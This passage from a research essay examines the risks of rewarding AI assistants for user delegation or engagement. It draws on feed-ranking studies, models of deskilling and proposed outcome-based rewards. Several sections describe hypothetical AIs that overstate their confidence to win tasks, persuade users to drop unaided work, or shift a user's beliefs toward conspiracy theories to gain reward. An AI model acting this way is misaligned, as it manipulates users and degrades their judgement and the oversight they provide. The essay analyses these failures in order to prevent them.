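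Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore produce feeds that agree with them more, much as people who rate chatbots tend to reward agreement.

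This drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell without the extra exposure to the reader's own side. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. A platform with a larger pool of tweets might have found civil ones from the other side that people were happy to read.

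In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest why engagement ranking selects posts that people don't want. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from the accounts users followed tended to express the users' own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with those of users (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

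Replies may be the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, but Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores $0.1+27\times0.001=0.127$. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores $0.02+27\times0.01=0.29$, so the post that people want to argue with ranks higher. If they do argue, the algorithm may show them more posts like it.

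Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. But the same mistake would be easy to make with an AI assistant. If a developer counted messages as a sign of interest, a woman who sent twenty messages disputing the AI's choice of pension fund would look enthusiastic.

### Longer tests and satisfaction surveys

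Platforms have known for years that short-term engagement can be misleading. In some of their longer experiments, the early effect on engagement later reversed. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer protections against clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of posts. After two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but within three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

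These longer tests still measure use. To learn what users think of the content, five of the seven platforms at the workshop had begun to survey them about individual items and use the answers in ranking. These surveys get very few answers. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, gets less than one for every 10,000 views. It asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026).

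Platforms therefore train models to predict what people would have answered, much as RLHF uses a reward model in place of raters. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated only about 0.2 with the real answers. With a correlation that low, a video can easily get a high predicted rating for reasons that have little to do with satisfaction.

Surveys can still improve a feed. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on viewers' survey answers about how well a video matched their interests. When the older rules judged that a video matched a viewer's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings are weak evidence by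 themselves because Meta had trained the model to predict answers to a similar survey. Violations of the platform's content rules also fell by 0.34%, which is more independent evidence, but the change is small.

People's opinions of a platform as a whole are much harder to change. In 2018, Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions". Cunningham and colleagues report that this led 0.5% more people to give the highest satisfaction rating. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. The change may still have been worthwhile, since a single feed may have little influence on someone's well-being. But a company will usually be able to detect how a change affects clicks long before it can detect how it affects people's lives.

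### When the survey becomes the target

A recommender that uses surveys can still end up optimizing for engagement, depending on which question is asked. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared three questions that Meta asked users about videos: whether the video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The paper judged each question by how well the answers helped predict whether someone would come back the next day. Without any survey answers, the model predicted this correctly 78% of the time. Answers about returning raised the figure to 83%, while the other two questions made no significant difference.

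In a 14-day test, ranking partly by predicted answers to the question about returning increased visits per user by about 0.03% and reduced negative feedback by about 1.5%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any longer-term value to users. Of the three questions, "Was this video worth your time?" is the closest to a question about value, but it fails their test because it doesn't help predict return. A company that keeps only questions that predict return will end up with a survey that measures return.

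Other researchers have used engagement to check methods meant to measure what engagement misses. *MTRec* (2025) describes a way to infer satisfaction that clicks don't capture. When a video platform with tens of millions of daily users tried it, viewing time rose by about 7%, which the paper treats as proof of better recommendations. The recommendations may well have improved, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, viewing time also rises when the feed gets worse. Li and colleagues validated Kuaishou's questionnaire partly by showing that satisfied users engaged more with the video. Some agreement between answers and behaviour is reassuring, but a questionnaire is only useful if the two sometimes differ.

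The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Participants in the workshop said that people almost always give a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get different answers. "Would you hand this decision over?" resembles Meta's question about returning, because both are about what people will do rather than whether it will be good for them.

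### Where the comparison with AI assistants fails

There is rarely a right answer about which video a person should see, so a platform has little besides the user's reactions to judge its recommendations by. Many decisions people delegate to an assistant do have better and worse answers, and a developer can check them if the results arrive soon enough. For example, a developer can check whether the assistant booked a flight, or look up the charges of a pension fund it chose.

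People also want different things from feeds and advisers. Someone who opens a video app to relax may be glad that it is gripping, but she doesn't have a similar reason to want a financial adviser who is good at talking her into things. So engagement could be a tolerable target for entertainment but a bad one for advice.

Impulse should matter less in handing over a pension than in watching one more video, because handing over a pension is more deliberate, like the decision to open the app in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Small, repeated permissions are closer to scrolling, and many Claude Code users seem to approve permission prompts by reflex.

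Assistants could also be worse than feeds in one way, because they can write a new pitch for every user, while a feed mostly chooses among things other people have made. Even so, a feed has so much to choose from that Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a host who can engineer chips to maximize how many a guest eats. The comparison fits an assistant even better.

Despite these differences, developers of assistants have as much reason as platforms not to mistake behaviour for endorsement. What users do can depend heavily on the default. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to do so, while 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default. Claude Code's automatic mode is now the default for many users, so it is hard to tell from their use of it how willing they are to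 delegate.

Measuring over a longer period would help less with some delegated decisions than with feeds. People tire of clickbait within months or years because they see it for themselves, but a poor pension fund can go unnoticed for decades.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could compare survey answers with engagement instead of optimizing the answers, which makes the surveys less likely to become targets. If the changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform could rely less on engagement. A developer could similarly ask a sample of users, once they have seen some results, whether they are glad they delegated. If a smaller share are glad as delegation increases, training may be rewarding something other than good decisions, although people may also have started to delegate harder decisions. The comparison is informative only as long as the developer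 doesn't train on the answers or use them to choose between models.

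## How delegating changes the person whose judgement is the signal

A developer who later asks users whether they are glad they delegated relies on their judgement, which delegating can weaken. Someone who hands over a kind of work gets less practice at it, so her own results get worse and she notices fewer of the AI's mistakes. Both changes make her more willing to delegate again, even if the AI has not improved.

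### Why the same AI earns more delegation

The engineer values a working feature at 10 and counts the effort of building one as a loss of 4, and the AI's fee is 1. While she is in practice, 80% of her features work, so she gains 4 on average by building one herself. Delegating to an AI that succeeds 40% of the time would gain her only 3, so she should refuse it. Suppose she delegates anyway for some months, perhaps because the AI overstated its chances, and her own success rate drops to 60%. Building a feature herself now gains her only 2, and her delegation threshold has fallen from 50% to 30%. Delegating to the same AI is now the right choice, but it gains her 3, less than the 4 she used to gain by building features herself.

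Her estimate of the AI can also rise as she notices fewer of its failures. If an AI fails at 30 tasks in 100, it appears to succeed 76% of the time when she notices four failures in five, and 88% of the time when she notices only two in five. Lowering her threshold was a sensible response to her own decline, while the higher estimate is a mistake, but an observer can't tell from her yes which of the two led her to delegate.

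### A model with two long-run outcomes

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this loop for someone with a steady supply of similar tasks. Her skill $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, and she delegates a share $d$ of the tasks to an AI with skill $\theta_a$. The error on a task is the squared distance from perfect, so hers is $(1-\theta)^2$. Skill and delegation then change together:

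$$\dot\theta=\theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-d)(1-\theta)-\Delta\, d\,\theta\big],$$

$$\dot d=\kappa\, d(1-d)\big[(1-\theta)^2-(1-\theta_a)^2\big].$$

In the first equation, $(1-d)(1-\theta)$ is what she learns from the tasks she does herself, and $\Delta d\theta$ is what she forgets by delegating the rest. In the second, she delegates more whenever the AI's error is smaller than hers, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

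If she always delegated the same share of her tasks, her skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. With $\Delta=2$ and a 30% share, that level is 0.54. If she adjusts that share in response to results, there are two stable outcomes. In one, she does everything herself and her skill approaches 1. In the other, she delegates everything and her skill falls to 0, which stands for the ability a person keeps without practice.

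Her early habits can decide which outcome she reaches. Suppose she and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, and $\Delta=2$ again. If she delegates less than a third of her tasks, she learns more than she forgets, overtakes the AI and begins to delegate less. Above a third, the reverse happens, so she falls behind the AI and delegates more. Two equally skilled people who start at 30% and 36% therefore end up at opposite extremes. The threshold is lower for people who start with less skill, and when the AI is better. If she and the AI were both at 0.8, delegating more than a ninth of her tasks would start the decline.

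Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the model with invented data on one learner, who uses an AI with a skill of 0.8 and therefore an error of 0.04. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two follow from the model.

| Period | Share delegated | Her skill | Her own error | Average error with delegation | Her error had she never delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
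| 2 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.102 | 0.087 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.130 | 0.103 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.031 |

In every period the AI does better than she currently does, so delegating a little more looks right each time. But with practice alone, her skill would have reached about 0.82 by the fourth period, slightly better than the AI's. The limit for someone with her starting skill is below 10%, so by delegating 20% in the first period she was already on the way to full delegation.

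The model also implies that anyone who starts out worse than the AI will eventually do worse with it than they would have without it, and that a better AI delays this point. This result depends heavily on the assumption that practice eventually makes anyone perfect. If an AI is better at a task than any person can become, delegating the task may weaken a person's skill and still be the better choice. The model also leaves out anything the person might learn in the time saved.

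### When the AI is withdrawn or gets worse

Huang and Vishnoi don't simulate the loss of the AI, but its effect can be calculated from their equations for work without it. If the learner in the table lost the AI in the fourth period, her average error would jump from 0.114 to 0.160, and she would need about 1.3 periods of full practice to regain her starting skill. Someone who delegated everything and whose skill had fallen to 0.05 would see her error jump from 0.04 to 0.90, and she would need about six periods to get back to 0.70. The decline is reversible in the model, but recovery would take too long to help someone who needs the skill on the day the AI fails.

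An AI that gets worse while remaining available can do more lasting damage. If its skill dropped from 0.8 to 0.65 in the first period, when the learner's skill is 0.70, she would delegate less. If the same drop came in the fourth period, when her skill has fallen to 0.60, the AI would still be better than she is, so she would keep delegating more. A developer who tracked only her willingness to delegate would then have no sign that the product had got worse.

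In another version of the model, people respond to how good they think the AI is, and rewarding an AI for delegation gives it an incentive to exaggerate its skill. For example, a person with a skill of 0.75 might delegate a fifth of her tasks to an AI whose skill is 0.7 but appears to be 0.8. With $\Delta=2$, she delegates more and more, and her skill declines until it falls below the AI's actual skill and her results seem to confirm the exaggeration.

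Adding a penalty to delegation has the opposite effect. Adding 0.05 to the perceived error of an AI with a skill of 0.8 makes it only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.7, which leaves people more room to delegate without losing their skill. An employer could create such a penalty by requiring some unaided work, but training an AI to maximize willingness to delegate would reward it for arguing people out of that requirement.

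Nobody has yet fitted these equations to data from real people. Huang and Vishnoi explain how it could be done and suggest stated willingness to delegate as one measure of $d$. Measuring skill is harder, because people choose which tasks to do themselves. An experimenter would have to assign some unaided tasks at random.

### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and a standard measure of their work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In a Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from before and after hospitals introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review with early figures from the study, reports that the detection rate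 fell from 28.4% to 22.1%. The margins of error imply roughly 1,450 examinations in all.

A fall of six percentage points is large, but the study was observational, so *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises caution. The patients or working conditions may have changed along with the technology.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

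| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the AI. Once they no longer had it, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. But the trial doesn't rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

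There is less evidence on trainees, but it is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had not.

### Losing skill while relying on a better tool

Even if the Polish decline is real, the doctors may be right to rely on AI. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients at four centres, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with AI and 46.6% without it. Unlike in Norway, the gain was significant only among experienced doctors. Patients care whether somebody finds the growth, and a doctor who refused the AI to preserve her own skill would probably miss more growths.

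A doctor can be justified in relying on an AI even if she has lost skill, because reliance is justified if the AI improves on what she can do now, while skill loss is measured against her past unaided work. Suppose a clinic gained the 12.5 points from the Danish study whenever it used AI and lost the 6.3 points from the Polish study whenever it didn't. Its overall results would improve if it used AI in more than about a third of its examinations. The two studies had very different patients, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests the damage depends a good deal on how often people have to work without the AI.

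Whether the doctor's lost skill matters also depends on whether she is there to catch the AI's mistakes. If she is, the loss matters even when the AI is always available. A developer who measures only how readily she uses the AI can't tell whether the AI has improved or her own skill has declined.

### Learning to program with AI

Delegating can keep beginners from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the GPT-4o assistant could write the complete solution to both. Afterwards, without AI, they took a quiz on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in code.

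Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that participants who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others, and that the difference was largest in debugging. Debugging is the skill a programmer most needs when checking an AI's work. On average the AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

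How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who left all the code to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Those who had it write the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

The experiment lasted about an hour and tested a new skill, so it can't show whether people forget old ones. Most of the participants were experienced programmers and may have seen little reason to learn a library they might never use again. But the result fits the model, in which people learn by doing tasks themselves, and the experiment used random assignment, which the colonoscopy studies lack.

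Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret, because someone who uses AI in place of practice can submit the same AI-assisted work as someone who uses it to practise better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025, and matched them to the entrants of two contests that ban AI. The patterns suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds keep out users who replaced practice with AI and let in those who used it to practise better.

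Companies that log AI use face the same difficulty. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that their data are far better at showing when people use skills they already have than when they form new ones. The paper says the available instruments would be poor at detecting whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale, but it doesn't claim that this is happening.

People can also gain skills by delegating. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Of these, 36.9% described work they could not do without AI, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as building and directing AI agents. Choudhuri worries that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the judgement. Someone who gets better at directing agents but worse at reading code may find more tasks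 to delegate and notice fewer faults in the agents' work.

### How approval habits change

Coding agents provide rare evidence of how people's supervision changes with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new Claude Code users typically used full automatic approval in 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range of experience, users also interrupted Claude more often, with interruptions rising from 5% to 9% of its turns.

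Anthropic interprets its data to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people simply stop paying attention. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This looks like justified reliance on a better tool.

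However, the interruption rate is a loose measure of vigilance. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions also replace rejections, because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer object by rejecting one. The figures can't show whether experienced users catch a larger or smaller share of Claude's mistakes. They also don't follow a fixed group of people, so users who disliked the tool may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

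Habits can change within a single session, too. In the experiment where a dangerous command replaced one of the permission prompts, testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. They had probably stopped reading the prompts, since they could hardly have forgotten in an afternoon which commands were dangerous. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and wasn't subject to fatigue. Leaving this particular check to a machine seems reasonable, but the testers' growing readiness to approve commands wasn't evidence for doing so, because the agent hadn't improved during the session.

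### Whose judgement should count

If an AI changes the person who scores it, a developer has to decide whether to use her judgement from before, during or after the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this into a formal problem. In standard reinforcement learning, one fixed function $R$ scores everything the AI does. In their version, the score also depends on the person's state of mind $m$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can alter $m$. If the AI takes the actions $x_0, x_1, \dots$, a developer could add up the scores in any of these ways:

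$$\underbrace{\sum_t R_{m_0}(x_t)}_{\text{before}}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_t R_{m_t}(x_t)}_{\text{during}}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_t R_{m_{\text{end}}}(x_t)}_{\text{after}}$$

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and scores the action at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then scores the same action at +100. If the AI is rewarded for his reactions as they occur, it loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so over three or more steps it gets the most reward by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time have this kind of objective.

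An AI scored on willingness to delegate could use a similar strategy. It might accept a few refusals while it persuades the engineer to stop writing code, because her later agreement would raise its score more than the refusals lowered it. Ordinary RLHF gives the AI little reason to plan ahead like this, but the engineer's skill can decline without any such plan. If the developer keeps collecting new answers from people like her and retraining on them, each round rewards the AI by a lower standard than the last.

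Using her later judgement doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI to help her eat healthily. If the AI maximizes her eventual satisfaction, it might soothe her worries about health because that is easier than changing her diet, and she would end up content. The engineer whose success rate has dropped to 60% is also glad to have the AI, and she is right to be, given what she can now do herself. Some Claude users later regretted messages it had written for them, but people can only feel that regret if they recognize that they could have done better.

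The remaining choice is to use her judgement from before the AI had any influence. When the engineer still built 80% of her features successfully, she would have refused an AI that succeeds 40% of the time, so this choice would protect her. But suppose she had distrusted AI because of one bad experience, and she then saw from a hundred results that a new model succeeds 90% of the time. Her earlier judgement would still count against delegating, even though she now has good reason to delegate. Carroll and colleagues call this problem "reward lock-in". An AI scored by Bob's initial views would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had been one from the start.

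Carroll and colleagues show that the formal model may not contain the information a developer would need to count good influence and ignore bad influence, because exactly the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence looks unwelcome and another in which it looks welcome. Similarly, a person's willingness to delegate might rise from 30% to 80% because she checked the AI's results or because she forgot how to do the work. To tell which, the developer would need evidence besides her answers, such as how well she does on unaided tasks.

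Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts. They find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI often does best by doing nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

One of the eight gives a reward for influence only when that influence is unambiguously desirable. A developer could apply this idea by counting the engineer's yes only if she would have agreed both before and after her skill declined. An AI that succeeds 90% of the time brings her 8 per feature, which beats the 4 she used to make and the 2 she makes now, so it would earn the reward. The AI that succeeds 40% of the time brings her 3, which is less than she used to make, so it would earn nothing. But the developer would need a record of how well she worked before she began to delegate,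 and no such record exists for someone who learned the job with an AI.

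## Ways to tie the reward to outcomes

Suppose a person has 100 decisions to make and would get 70 right by herself. Two AIs would each get 80 right. AI A flags 30 cases as doubtful, so she delegates the other 70, of which A gets 66 right. She decides the 30 herself and gets 18 right, for a total of 84. AI B sounds sure of everything, so she delegates all 100 and 80 are right. A reward for delegation favours B, because she delegates 100 decisions to B and only 70 to A, even though she ends up with four more correct decisions using A.

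The difference comes entirely from the 30 doubtful cases. She got 18 of them right, and A would have got only 14. B may know as much as A, but she can't tell from B's answers where her own judgement would be better.

### A score for appropriate reliance

A developer who wanted to reward A could count the right answers a person gains by delegating. For each decision $i$, let $d_i=1$ if she delegates it and 0 if she keeps it. Let $a_i=1$ if the AI decides correctly, and $h_i=1$ if she would have decided correctly herself. The score over $n$ decisions is

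$$S=\frac1n\sum_i d_i\,(a_i-h_i).$$

Decisions she keeps don't change the score. A delegated decision adds a point if the AI is right where she would have been wrong, and subtracts one if the AI is wrong where she would have been right. Of the 70 cases she delegated to A, A got 66 right and she would have got 52 right, so A scores $(66-52)/100=0.14$. B scores $(80-70)/100=0.10$. An AI can't raise this score by persuading her to delegate cases that she would handle better.

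The score leaves out her effort. Suppose the effort of making a decision herself offsets a fraction $k$ of the value of a right answer, so delegating saves her $k$ each time. A is then worth $0.14+0.7k$ and B is worth $0.10+k$, so B is better for her once $k$ exceeds about 0.13. Someone who finds the decisions tedious could reasonably prefer B, so a developer needs to know how much the effort matters to her before concluding that she delegates too much.

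Observing $h_i$ is also hard, because nobody sees what a person would have decided in the cases she delegated. A developer could estimate $h_i$ by asking people to decide a random sample of those cases themselves. But the people who like an AI most may refuse to work without it, as METR found with programmers.

In *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained simple classifiers on a related score, which gives 1 point for each right decision and subtracts penalties for mistakes and for the user's effort. The user sees a recommendation with a confidence level, accepts it if the confidence reaches her delegation threshold, and otherwise solves the problem herself. The AI's accuracy below the threshold doesn't affect the result, so the training concentrates on the cases she would accept.

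On one artificial dataset, a classifier trained this way was 16 percentage points less accurate than a conventional one, but the team's score rose by 0.165, so the most accurate AI is not always the most useful one. On four real datasets, including ones on credit and reoffending, the gain was at most 0.018. The method also assumes that the user can rely on the AI's confidence, and a reward for delegation undermines that assumption.

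Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) also say, in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, that designers should aim for "appropriate reliance, rather than maximum acceptance". They would measure success by whether people delegate, check and intervene when they should, not just by whether they approve.

### Showing people only the track record

The simplest way to tie the reward to outcomes is to show raters the AI's track record and hide everything it says. For example, a rater might learn only that an AI got 83 of its last 100 similar decisions right, and then say whether she would delegate the next one to it. The tone, length and stated confidence of the AI's answers can't affect her choice if she never sees them.

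The evidence for this is indirect. The trivia players judged AIs more accurately from their results than from their explanations, but were often slow to react to mistakes.

Short track records can be misleading. If one AI is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and each has 20 results, the worse one will have the better record in about 18% of comparisons. With 100 results each, this falls to about 4%. An AI could also build a good record by taking easy cases, so someone else has to choose the cases and mark the answers.

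A developer with enough results to show a rater could train on those results directly. The rater's answer would then mainly add information about her delegation threshold, which is useful, but she can supply it without judging any particular AI. If a decision produces no results for decades, the developer has no record to show her.

### Asking after the results are in

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the AI can influence her guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this teaches AIs to raise people's hopes. They propose showing the rater a plausible outcome before she rates the advice. A language model simulates what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen next. It doesn't assume the AI's claims are true when it simulates the consequences, so the AI can't, for example, make a bad purchase look good by exaggerating.

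They tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can learn about the products only by asking the assistant. Buying a product without the feature is worth −1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a suitable product is worth up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable product.

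Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models, using a larger one as the customer, the rater and the simulator. They then recruited 200 people to shop with an assistant trained either on immediate ratings or on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

| | Immediate ratings | Ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Customer's rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
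| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, customers rated the two assistants almost equally. But those who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. If the developer had also asked customers before they learned the outcome which assistant they would let shop for them, the answers would probably have been as uninformative as the ratings.

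The experiment is a favourable case for hindsight, because a customer can see at once whether her television has the right resolution. A simulator for pensions would have to predict the next 25 years. Its mistakes would teach the AI to choose the funds that the simulator overrates, though they wouldn't give it a reason to mislead the woman about her options. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture decisions whose effects unfold over many stages.

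A developer could avoid the simulator by waiting for real results before asking people for feedback. This takes longer, and people may blame a sound decision for a bad result that was due to luck. They may also have lost skill in the meantime and lowered their standards as a result.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

AI B's fault was that it sounded sure of everything, and a developer can train against this directly where answers are checkable. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best expected score to someone who reports what she really believes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used one to train a language model. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. It earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that result. If the answer has a chance $p$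 of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

This combination can fail with other scoring rules. For example, the developer might replace the squared difference with another well-known proper rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. A model that gave an answer it knew to be wrong, with zero confidence, would then earn 0. If it instead gave an answer with an even chance of being right and reported 50% confidence, it would earn about −0.19 on average, so it would do better by being wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that this problem goes away if the scoring rule is bounded, meaning that no single answer can lose an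 unlimited amount.

They compared their method with ordinary training on right and wrong answers, using a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

| | Ordinary training | With the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, familiar type of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, familiar type of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
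| Calibration error, unfamiliar questions | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |

The improvement is large, with almost no loss of accuracy. But a gap of 0.21 still matters to someone with a threshold of 70%, because an AI that reports 85% confidence might be right only 64% of the time.

Calibration also isn't enough. If B said "80%" about every case, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the person wouldn't know which cases to keep. A does get a lower penalty under the scoring rule. Its average would be 0.11 if it said 94% about the cases it was confident in and 47% about those it flagged, while B's is 0.20 if it always claims certainty and 0.16 if it always says 80%. In the experiment, the trained model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful, but well short of A's ability to pick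 out its weak cases.

### When the AI has a stake in the decision

The guarantee of honesty holds only if the AI's report affects nothing except its score. Suppose the developer adds a bonus $b$ whenever the person delegates, and she delegates if the AI reports at least 70%. If the AI has a 60% chance of success, reporting 70% lowers its expected score by $(0.7-0.6)^2=0.01$, so it gains by exaggerating if the bonus is any larger than that. More generally, the AI gains by exaggerating whenever its true chance is below her threshold by less than $\sqrt b$. With a bonus of 0.09, it would exaggerate on any task where its chance was between 40% and 70%.

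The same thing can happen without an explicit bonus. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the model earned a reward for every answer. But outside such experiments, a developer may learn the result of a task only if someone delegates it, and the AI then earns nothing for tasks that people keep. If it reports 70% and gets the job, its expected reward under their formula is

$$p^2-(0.7-p)^2=1.4p-0.49,$$

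which is positive whenever $p$ is above 35%. The AI would therefore oversell every task on which its chance was between 35% and 70%. It would face much the same temptation as the strategic agent in the Confidence Game, despite a scoring rule designed to make it honest.

The developer could fix this by having the AI also attempt the tasks people chose not to delegate, without showing them the results, and scoring its confidence on those too. Its score would then no longer depend on whether anyone delegated. This is easy to do with a coding task that an engineer also does herself. The AI could manage a simulated pension alongside the real one, but the results would still take 25 years.

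Another solution is to reward the AI by however much the person gains. Compared with building the feature herself, the engineer with a threshold of 0.7 gains 3 if a delegated feature works and loses 7 if it doesn't. If the AI's reward matched those amounts, its expected reward would be $3p-7(1-p)=10p-7$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.7. It would have no reason to seek work that she should do herself. This is the appropriate-reliance score weighted by her gains and losses, and it has the same weakness, since the developer has to know what she would have achieved alone.

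### Choosing how much help to give

A developer can also leave the AI's answers unchanged and train a second system to decide when and how people see them. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a task in which people chose exercises for fictional characters. The system could show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer help on request, or offer none. It learned from data on 142 earlier participants which form of help led to the most correct answers, or to the most learning. It also accounted for how much each person enjoyed effortful thinking.

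In the first experiment, with 316 people, participants who enjoyed thinking hard got 75% right with the system trained for accuracy, compared with 59% by themselves and 71.4% for the AI that made the recommendations. The system achieved this mostly by showing the AI's recommendations when they were right and withholding them when they were wrong. A reward for delegation would not train the system to withhold recommendations.

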